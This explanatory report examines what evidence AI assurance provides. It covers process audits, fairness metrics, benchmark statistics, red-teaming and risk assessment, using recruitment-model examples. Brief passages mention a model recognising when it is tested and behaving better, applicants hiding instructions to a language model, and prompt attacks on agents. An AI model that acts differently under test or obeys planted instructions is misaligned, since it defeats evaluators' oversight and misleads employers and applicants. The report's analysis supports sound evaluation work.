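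Records can show what people did as well as what a policy required. The logs under Reproducibility 3.4.1 include whether a person accepted or rejected the system's recommendation. Suppose the logistics firm requires a recruiter to review every rejection the system recommends. If the log shows that recruiters accepted all of the last 3,000, the firm has reason to doubt that the reviews have much effect, even if the rule is well written.

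### Where process checks fall short

Much of this evidence comes from the company under assessment. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. An external auditor helps with both problems but may still depend on records the company wrote.

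Those records may not match what happens. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers often treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once. If such a team has to produce evidence for an assessment, it may well write the documents afterwards, from memory. Verma and colleagues also cite Power's 1996 argument that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations change their work to produce something an auditor can examine, which can improve the work or merely add paperwork. Under Security 5.1.1, for instance, a company can show that its staff understand AI security risks with attendance records from a training course, which are much easier to produce than direct evidence of understanding.

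Counting completed items creates another problem, because the items differ so much in importance. Two companies could each complete 105 of the 107 process checks. The first might not have published general information about its use of AI or put a privacy policy on its website, while the second might have no incident plan and have never assessed its residual risk. Most customers would worry far more about the second company. ISO's distinction between major and minor failures and the financial framework's selection of objectives by stage both improve on a plain count, but neither ranks the items by the harm that would follow if a particular system lacked them.

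Finally, a completed process check does not measure whether the practice works. For example, a company can answer "Yes" to a check for an incident plan by supplying only the plan. It could add the results of a rehearsal, including how long staff took to switch the model off, and a careful assessor would probably ask for them.

### Whether certified processes change outcomes

Certifiers look for effectiveness, so a certificate ought to be better evidence than a completed checklist. ISO 9001 is an older standard for quality management. UKAS, which accredits certifiers in the United Kingdom, argues that a customer runs significantly higher risks with a supplier not certified to it, because no accredited body has assessed what that supplier can do.

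The argument does not justify treating an unassessed risk as a high one. An uncertified supplier may be excellent, but the customer lacks the information to know. Whether certified suppliers perform better is a separate question that requires data on outcomes.

A lower complaint rate among certified employers does not by itself show that certification reduced complaints, because those employers may have had fewer to begin with. Suppose certified employers receive 2 complaints of unfair rejection per 1,000 applicants, and uncertified employers receive 4. If the certified employers were already at 2 before they applied for certification, it did not lower their rate. A useful study would follow both groups from before certification until some time after it, and would compare employers of similar size doing similar work.

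The number of complaints is also a poor measure of outcomes. A company that sets up a proper complaints channel to pass its audit may receive more complaints even while it treats applicants better. Independent tests on the same set of applications, before and after certification, would avoid that problem.

There has been little time to collect this sort of evidence for AI management systems, because ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023 and ISO published the rules for the bodies that certify companies against it only in July 2025. Until such comparisons exist, a certificate is reasonable evidence that a company manages AI in an organised way, but weak evidence that its systems do less harm than those of its uncertified competitors.

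### Records and later accountability

Defenders of process checks can accept most of these objections and still argue that the records are valuable even when the practice is poor. Verma and colleagues argue that documentation, traceable data and access to logs let outsiders scrutinise a system and hold people responsible, even if no one can explain how the model works.

In the logistics firm's register, for example, the entry "Unfair rejection: medium" is almost worthless as evidence that the risk was under control. But if a rejected applicant complains two years later, an investigator can ask who entered "medium", what they based it on and why it never changed. The supplier's test report, filed next to the entry, would show that the firm could have known the tests covered only office jobs. Without the register, the firm's managers could more easily say that nobody had thought of the problem.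 A false "Yes" in a checklist also helps an investigator, because it commits the company to a claim that someone can later disprove. Knowing this, some managers may answer more carefully.

This reply is persuasive, but it depends on the records surviving and on someone having the power to demand them. Verma and colleagues note that in AI, unlike in healthcare, the requirements for keeping documentation are neither clearly specified nor rigorously enforced. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs. AI Verify is voluntary, and under Reproducibility 3.4.1 a company stores its logs for "a reasonable duration", which the company itself defines. If the logistics firm deletes its logs after six months, an applicant who complains after two years will have little evidence.

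## Evidence from measurement: what technical tests establish

Someone has to run a recruitment model to find out how often it rejects suitable people, though a document can show who approved it. Five of AI Verify's 112 items call for such a measurement. Each measurement produces a number, and what a reader can conclude from it depends on choices the tester made before the test.

### From a property to a number

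Suppose the software company wants to test whether its scoring model treats two groups of applicants, A and B, fairly. The tester needs a fairness metric, meaning a rule that turns the model's outputs into a number, and a set of applications to run the model on. The tester also sets a threshold, preferably before seeing any results. The tester then runs the model and calculates how much the result might change with a different sample.

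One common metric is the impact ratio, which New York City's bias-audit law uses. It is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the model selects 60 of 200 applicants in Group A and 40 of 200 in Group B, the rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and Group B's impact ratio is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. A rule of thumb from US federal guidelines of 1978 treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A company that had adopted 0.8 as its threshold would fail this model.

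With only 200 applicants in each group, chance could explain part of the gap. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200), or about 0.18, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.94. So the test is good evidence that the model selects from Group B at a lower rate, but the true ratio could still be above 0.8. If the company tested 2,000 applicants per group and found the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.60 to 0.74, and the model would clearly fall below 0.8.

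The interval covers only random variation in sampling from one pool of applicants. It would be just as narrow if every application came from the wrong pool, as happened when the logistics firm relied on results from office jobs.

Robustness tests follow the same steps. Item 6.1.1 of the AI Verify Foundation's framework compares accuracy with and without noise. For a language model, the noise might be typos, synonyms or changed punctuation. The drop in accuracy depends on how much noise the tester adds, so a reader needs to see some of the altered inputs to interpret the drop.

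### How the metric can change the verdict

The impact ratio takes no account of whether applicants are suitable. The false negative rate does: it is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects. A model has false-negative-rate parity if that share is the same in every group. Here is one way the 400 applicants might divide, using recruiters' ratings to decide who is suitable:

| | Group A | Group B |
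|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Selected | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable | 72 | 48 |
| Suitable and selected | 54 | 36 |
| Suitable but rejected | 18 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |

The model rejects a quarter of the suitable applicants in each group, so it passes on false-negative-rate parity but fails on the impact ratio. The opposite can also happen. Suppose the model selects 60 people from each group, 54 of them suitable, but Group B has 108 suitable applicants. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet the model rejects half of the suitable applicants in Group B and only a quarter in Group A.

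The company could adjust the model to satisfy both metrics, for example by selecting 8 more people from Group B, all of them unsuitable. This would raise the impact ratio to 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 and leave the false negative rate at 25%, but the number of unsuitable people selected from that group would rise from 4 to 12.

Which metric is better depends partly on how much one trusts the ratings. If recruiters have underrated Group B for years, the true number of suitable applicants is higher than 48, and a model that copies the recruiters will still show equal false negative rates. The impact ratio would show a gap, but not whether it comes from a biased model or a real difference between the two pools.

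Under item 7.1.1 of AI Verify, the system's owner chooses the metric. Item 7.5.1 lists ten options for models that sort people into classes, including both of the metrics above, and suggests a decision tree for picking one. Under 7.7.1, the company consults affected communities on the right definition of fairness "where feasible". A company could still try several metrics and report the one its model passes, so a reader should check when the company chose its metric and what reasons it gave.

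### Benchmarks and red-teaming

Fairness metrics like these work when a model makes decisions that a tester can count. A language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant needs a different approach, such as the benchmarks and red-teaming in AI Verify's tests for generative AI. Because a benchmark may produce thousands of answers, testers often have another language model grade them. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers such automated evaluations and gives scale and consistency as their main advantages. But the grading model can repeat the same mistake across many answers, so testers need to check a sample of its marks.

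Suppose a red team attacks the model for two weeks and finds 12 prompts that make it insult an applicant. The team has shown that such failures are possible, and the company can try to fix them. But the count doesn't give a failure rate, because the team chose prompts it thought likely to cause trouble and adapted them to what it had already found. If the team had found nothing, that result would mean little to someone who didn't know how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked and what access they had.

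It makes sense to use both benchmarks and red-teaming, because a benchmark measures how often known problems occur and red-teamers may find problems that nobody thought to include in it.

### Ruling out rare failures

Even a very low failure rate can matter if the failure is serious or the system has many users. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

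| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 500,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the real failure rate could be zero. But a result of no failures in 300 tests does not rule out 5,000 failures a year at an agency that processes 500,000 applications. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

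The calculation also assumes the test prompts are a random sample of real use. If a company produces 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals, the trials are not independent, and in the worst case the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%. The rule does not apply to attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random.

### NIST's work on benchmark practice

NIST published two documents on AI evaluation in early 2026, both involving its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center released a draft guide to benchmark practice, AI 800-2, on 30 January and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to define objectives, select benchmarks, run an evaluation, and analyse and report the results. NIST says benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but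 cannot meet every objective.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the recommendations in more detail. Evaluators should write down what ability they want to measure and how they will use the result, and then note whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only a proxy. They should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope. They should take special care when a model has internet access, since it could look up the answers. Benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less well where answers are subjective or people take part in the process.

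A second document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), proposed better statistics for benchmark results. Evaluators usually report one accuracy figure, which could refer to performance on the particular questions in the benchmark (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider class of similar questions (generalized accuracy).

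A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, and gives the same answers every time, has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a wider class, the model's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across that class, has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. The tester would need new questions to narrow that interval, because repeating the same ones would produce the same answers.

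According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer choosing between two such models for its own science questions would have no firm reason to prefer the one with the higher score.

AI 800-3 uses a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, where p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the language model's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. The evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution in order to estimate performance on questions outside the benchmark. Across 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check.

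The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, but they were more consistent on individual questions about a table of penguins than on those about whether an argument was valid.

### Accuracy and consistency

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, explains why inconsistency matters in practice. If a system with 70% accuracy fails the same tasks every time, a company can identify those tasks and give them to a person. But the system might fail different tasks on each run, leaving the company unable to tell which results to distrust. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Across models released between early 2024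 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary and recommend that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement.

A newer benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar gap in the latest models. Researchers at Google gave 18 models 544 prompts on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that share its logic. The researchers ran every prompt six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, or 16 runs in a row.

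This standard is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a family has four prompts, and a model answers three of them correctly on all six runs and the fourth on five of six. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But the chance that four randomly chosen runs of the fourth prompt are all correct is 5/15, so the family's consistency score is only 33%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 runs |
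|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 runs. If errors occurred at random, the drop would have been larger, since a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 runs right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than 70% because it mostly failed on the same few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every run, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

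Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that had tripped up at least one of several earlier models, so these results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People made mistakes too. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, even though the researchers had already dropped those that fewer than three of four raters solved. Nobody tested whether the raters could answer 16 prompts in a row. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how models compare with people, but good evidence that a model can score high on single tries and still be inconsistent.

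Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The top nine models were consistent on 83% to 97% of text-only families and 64% to 89% of families with images. The text-only range is more relevant to a company whose system reads only text.

Test results also depend on a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks was 97.5% at high reasoning effort but 55.1% at low effort, where the model does less computation before each answer. If a company tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, it has tested a different configuration from the one its customers use.

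AI Verify covers consistency in Reproducibility 3.6.1, a process check in which a company runs the model several times and sees whether the output stays within limits the owner accepts. IMDA does not label it a technical test, but it may be as informative as some of the checks that IMDA does label that way.

### When a good score misleads

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property its users think it measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give the example of mathematical reasoning. A benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems, which is not quite the same as reasoning, because a model may get some answers right by recalling similar problems. The test of the recruitment model has a similar weakness. The software company tested the model against recruiters' ratings, so a good result shows that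 the model agrees with recruiters. To find out whether it picks people who do the job well, the company would need job performance records, including for people the model scored low.

Leaked test data can inflate a score even if the benchmark is otherwise well designed. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are published. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data and the model gets all of them right, along with 60% of the others. Its score is 72%, but on new questions it would get 60%. Real scores are harder to break down. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes them to a mixture of memorised material, real generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. Models with more leaked data were also more sensitive to changes in wording, so rewording the questions is one way to look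 for leaks.

Another remedy is to keep the data private. On 24 July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Organisations supply private datasets, and developers submit models to be tested on them. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests. Keeping data private addresses leaks but not generalisation, and NIST warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

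Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions. Such mistakes are common. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 families of prompts that people could solve after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong answers and similar faults. They released 112 of the final 544 prompts and kept the rest private, which lets outsiders inspect a sample without exposing the whole benchmark.

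Coverage is a harder problem to solve. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any test set. Testers can only include situations they think of, and nobody at the software company thought of seasonal workers with long gaps in employment. Humanity's First Exam consists of single questions that models answer without tools, so its scores provide little evidence about long conversations or systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

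Finally, a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. This assumption is safe for a simple scoring model but less safe for an advanced language model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports increased signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more trials only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests. A company might see no failures in 300,000 trials and still have no useful bound on failures in real use. Testers can make their prompts resemble real requests and compare the results with deployment records, but it is hard to be sure that a model cannot tell a test from real use.

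### What the NIST security proof covers

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that seems to set a more basic limit. As NIST describes it, no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt from making an AI system disregard its rules. The paper, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) models the guardrails that enforce a policy against unacceptable prompts as a checker. This is a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof the program can verify. He first assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless text. His main theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it cannot confirm.

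The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
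2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
3. This program is short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. The checker therefore never confirms the statement for any x, even though it is true for infinitely many.

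Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but that does not follow from the theorem alone. The statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs that output a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. The theorem would still hold for a guardrail that blocked every prompt, which would be useless but would let no attack through. The search in step 2 also relies on a way to list the forbidden prompts, which is most of what a guardrail needs.

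Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false. A checker should not confirm a false statement, so this case does not reveal any limitation.

Experience supports the practical claim better than the theorem does. Attackers can disguise a request as poetry, role-play or a picture made of text characters, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. His advice is sound whether or not the proof holds. He recommends that organisations keep red-teaming their systems, update the guardrails after each new attack, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

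Even if one accepts the conclusion in full, it applies only to security safeguards. A company that measures false negative rates on a sample of job applications makes no claim about every possible input, so the conclusion does not affect its result. The company would be wrong only if it presented a clean red-team report as evidence that no attack can succeed. Vassilev also points out that no organisation has the resources to try every prompt a modern model can accept. This applies to testing more widely, but it follows from the number of possible prompts, not from Gödel's theorems.

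### Deciding what score is good enough

Suppose the software company has avoided all these problems and can trust its finding that the model rejects 25% of suitable applicants in both groups. If one firm uses the scores only to decide which applications to read first, those people wait a few days longer. If another firm automatically rejects low scorers, a quarter of its suitable applicants lose their chance of a job. The same test result could therefore be acceptable at the first firm and unacceptable at the second. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers similarly suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that acts alone.

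AI Verify has no pass mark, so the company has to judge for itself whether its test scores are good enough. For generative AI, this might fall to the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team. This is reasonable for a framework that covers everything from chatbots to credit scoring, since no single pass mark could suit them all. However, the people who judge the scores may also be the ones who want to release the product.

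They also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. The impact ratio in the earlier example was 0.67, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.94. A buyer who requires evidence that the ratio is at least 0.8 would reject the model, while a buyer who rejects models only on evidence that the ratio is below 0.8 would accept it. Even with the same data and threshold, the two buyers differ over who should bear the risk when the evidence is inconclusive. That decision depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, which further analysis of these 400 applications cannot determine.

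## Evidence from the lifecycle: what risk assessment and monitoring establish

An organisation can judge whether a test score is good enough only if it knows how many people the model evaluates, what happens to those it rejects and whether anyone catches its mistakes. It gathers those facts through risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. NIST's framework lists the outcomes the organisation should reach, while ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from 2023, gives guidance on the process.

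The European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), has the same text. It follows the clauses of ISO 31000, a standard for managing risks of any kind, and adds advice on AI where needed. INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology, matches those clauses to NIST's four functions in its *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025). The committee found no match for the clause on communication and consultation. But NIST has a category on engaging with outsiders, Govern 5, so the two documents are probably closer than the crosswalk suggests.

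### The steps of the loop

Both documents describe a cycle that an organisation repeats for as long as it uses a system. Here are its steps, with the main NIST outcomes and ISO/IEC clauses for each:

| Step | NIST | ISO/IEC 23894 | Evidence produced | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Map 1.1, 1.5 | 6.3 | Description of the use and the people affected; a stated risk tolerance | Whether AI suits this purpose |
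| Identify risks | Map 4.1, 5.1 | 6.4.2 | List of possible harms and their causes | What to measure |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Map 5.1, Measure 2.3 | 6.4.3 | Test results, incident reports, figures on use | Which risks to deal with first |
| Compare with tolerance | Measure 2.6, Manage 1.1 | 6.4.4 | The estimate set against the limit | Whether to proceed |
| Choose controls | Manage 1.3, 2.1 | 6.5 | A plan for reducing each serious risk | What to change and what to spend |
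| Record residual risk | Manage 1.4 | 6.7 | A statement of the remaining risk | Whether others should rely on the system |
| Monitor | Measure 2.4, 3.1; Manage 4.1 | 6.6 | Logs, appeals, complaints, repeated tests | Whether the estimates still hold |
| Revise or withdraw | Manage 2.3, 2.4; Govern 1.7 | 5.7 | A record of the change or shutdown | Whether to keep using the system |

Suppose the logistics firm had followed these steps before using the recruitment model. It would have estimated that about 1,000 suitable people apply for warehouse jobs each year and decided to tolerate wrongly rejecting at most 10 of them. To identify risks, it would have consulted people outside the project, which ISO/IEC recommends partly because it can reveal people who are outliers in the data. A warehouse supervisor could have told the firm that seasonal workers often have long gaps in employment.

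The supplier then changes how the model treats those gaps, and the firm runs the new version on past warehouse applications. The new version rejects 2% of suitable applicants, which would be about 20 people a year, twice the firm's tolerance. The firm therefore has recruiters reread every rejection and assumes they will catch three-quarters of the mistakes, which leaves a residual risk of about 5 wrongful rejections a year. The firm records this figure, starts using the model and counts successful appeals. If there are more than 10 in a year, it will change the model or stop using it.

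The steps overlap. INCITS lists the assessment of likelihood and consequences under both Map and Measure. This is reasonable because an organisation needs a rough estimate to decide what to test, and can improve it with the results. The wording of a single outcome can also be too narrow. Under Manage 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document the residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". Rejected applicants are neither, but the firm should record the risk to them too.

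### From failure rate to expected harm

The firm's calculation works for many kinds of system:

expected failures reaching people = uses × failure rate × share not caught by controls

To compare different kinds of harm, an organisation can multiply the result by a severity weight. Suppose a lost chance of a job has a weight of 10, and a delay of a few days has a weight of 1. Here are four ways of using the recruitment model, all with the same failure rate of 2%:

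| Use of the model | Suitable applicants a year | Share not caught | Failures reaching people | Severity weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics firm, recruiters reread rejections | 1,000 | 25% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Logistics firm, no rereading | 1,000 | 100% | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Staffing agency, recruiters reread rejections | 200,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Staffing agency, scores only set the reading order | 200,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |

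The weighted harm varies by a factor of 200 with no change in the test score. The agency does less harm by using the scores only to set the reading order, even though four times as many failures reach people. But that conclusion depends on how heavily a delay is weighted compared with a lost job, which no test can determine. If a delay had a weight of 3, the last row would come to 12,000 and the agency would do better to reject people automatically and reread the rejections.

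The other inputs are uncertain too. If the true failure rate is between 1% and 4%, and recruiters miss between 10% and 50% of the mistakes, the agency could have anywhere from 200 to 4,000 failures rather than 1,000. If a test found no failures, the agency could use the upper bound from the 3/n rule as its worst-case failure rate.

An expected total also doesn't show how the failures are spread over time. The agency might wrongly reject 1,000 people evenly over a year, or all in one week after a faulty update. In the second case, someone watching the rejection rate could have stopped most of the harm.

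### Changes that a test before release cannot cover

A supplier cannot test for a use it does not know about. ISO/IEC therefore advises developers to keep track of further uses of their systems, and users to keep records throughout a system's life. With such records, the software company could have noticed that a customer was screening warehouse workers. Contracts and intellectual property can limit what a developer sees, and ISO/IEC advises organisations to include those limits in their risk management.

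Even if a model's use stays the same, its failure rate may change because the people it assesses change. Suppose a model rejects 40% of suitable applicants who have a long gap in employment and 2% of the rest. If 5% of suitable applicants have such a gap, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. If the employer then starts recruiting in a tourist region and the share with gaps rises to 30%, the failure rate rises to 13.4%, although the model is unchanged.

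Monitoring can reveal this kind of drift if there is enough data. An employer that checks the model's decisions on 50 suitable applicants a month would expect one mistake at a failure rate of 2% and two at 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants a month, the rise from 20 mistakes to 40 would be obvious.

The people who use the model can also change. Recruiters who reread rejections may come to trust the scores, and so catch three-quarters of the mistakes in January but only a quarter by December. At the logistics firm, wrongful rejections would then rise from a rate of 5 a year to 15, while the model would still pass its original test. ISO/IEC also mentions deskilling, where people lose expertise because an AI system increasingly supports their decisions. Recruiters who had lost the habit of judging applications would be a weak control, and the firm would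 struggle without the model.

Some people will misuse a system. Applicants might hide instructions to a language model in their applications to raise their scores, or managers might use a hiring score to decide whom to dismiss. Testers can check for either problem if somebody has thought of it, and the purpose of the risk identification step is to think of such problems.

ISO/IEC warns that a system may affect more people than an organisation first expected. If people hear that the logistics firm rejects anyone with a career break, some carers will stop applying. A test on a set of applications cannot include people who never applied, although the firm might notice that fewer carers are applying.

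Finally, a risk assessment can end in a decision not to use AI. Under Manage 2.1, an organisation considers alternatives without AI, and ISO/IEC suggests comparing the risks of a new AI system with those of the system it would replace. If the logistics firm receives 2,000 applications a year and a recruiter spends four minutes on each, the work takes about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. The firm might decide that saving part of this time does not justify 5 wrongful rejections a year. For a fair comparison, it should also estimate how many suitable people the recruiter would reject.

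### How consistently people rate the same risk

When organisations have no measurements of a risk, they usually ask people to score its likelihood and severity. Several studies have checked whether different people give the same risk the same score, and agreement was mostly poor.

In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications on a four-point scale, with three raters assigned to each harm. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

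Experts do not necessarily rate risk consistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts assessed AI for mental health. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.161 for likelihood of harm and 0.186 for severity, where the researchers counted 0.60 as good. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised reliability only to 0.366 and 0.406. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and the researchers attribute this to principled differences between clinical approaches. If they are right, clearer instructions would not remove the disagreement, and an average score would hide it.

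An automated judge can score the same interaction differently on a second run. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored 57 interactions twice under identical settings. It gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every case gets the same level. For example, a judge that picked "low" at random for 92% of cases would agree with itself about 85% of the time. The low kappa may therefore partly reflect a lack of variety in the cases, but the 88% is still weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

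The best result comes from a study that asked much more specific questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people used a detailed rubric to score threats on 21 factors, and the researchers calculated each threat's severity from those scores. In 111 of 120 ratings, the result fell in the same severity band as the original assessor's. The researchers had already described the threats and fixed the system design, so the raters did not have to identify risks or guess how people would use the system. Their agreement also does not show that the bands were right. Still, the logistics firm could make its own questions more specific by asking its committee how many suitable applicants the model rejected in the last test, instead of how likely unfair rejection is.

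### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

Many organisations put their likelihood and severity scores into a risk matrix, a grid that rates risks from low to high. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

Suppose a firm calls an event "likely" if its probability is above 20% and "possible" if its probability is between 5% and 20%. It calls the harm "serious" if the event would affect between 100 and 1,000 people. In its risk matrix, a serious harm is a high risk if the event is likely and a medium risk if the event is possible.

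| Risk | Probability | People affected | Matrix rating | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update rejects one week's applicants | 25% | 120 | High | 30 |
| Data leak exposes applicants' records | 15% | 900 | Medium | 135 |

If the firm deals with the high risk first, it will spend its money on the update and leave a risk 4.5 times as large. The mistake happens because 120 people and 900 people fall into the same band. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller but would not eliminate them. Cox warned that matrices do especially badly when the more likely events are the less severe ones. This pattern is common because small accidents tend to happen more often than disasters.

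A risk matrix can still help start a discussion or separate trivial risks from grave ones. But an organisation that already has numerical estimates should compare them directly, and one that has only rough ranges can record those instead of replacing them with a colour.

### Tolerances, missing risks and unchecked controls

Even a perfect estimate of risk does not determine how much risk is acceptable. NIST (2023) leaves that decision to each organisation and notes that an analysis can reveal a trade-off without settling it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) presents this approach favourably because organisations work from their own uses and risk tolerances, and authority stays with those who deploy a system. They usually know more about the setting than the model's developer does.

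However, the logistics firm sets the tolerance for a risk that its applicants bear. If 100 employers each tolerate 10 wrongful rejections a year, together they may reject 1,000 suitable people a year without anyone having decided that this total is acceptable.

An assessment also covers only the risks that someone identified. Even if all 12 risks in a register are within tolerance, an unlisted thirteenth could make the total too high. ISO/IEC acknowledges that past information about AI may be limited because the technology is new. One of NIST's outcomes, Measure 3.3, is a way for affected people to report problems and appeal, which may reveal a missing risk. But an applicant with a career break who receives a standard rejection letter has little reason to suspect the model.

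The weakest number in the firm's calculation is its assumption that recruiters catch three-quarters of the mistakes. To check it, the firm could slip 40 applications from people it knows to be suitable into the rejections. If the recruiters pick out 12, they catch only 30% of mistakes. The residual risk would then be about 14 wrongful rejections a year instead of 5, which is above the firm's tolerance of 10. Under Measure 1.2, organisations regularly assess whether their controls are effective, but the firm could guess every other entry in its risk register.

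### How organisations have carried out the steps

In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI risks in sectors such as energy, water and finance. Nine agencies had written them under a presidential order. GAO judged the assessments on six activities drawn from federal guidance, including NIST's.

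| Activity | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify possible risks, with likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
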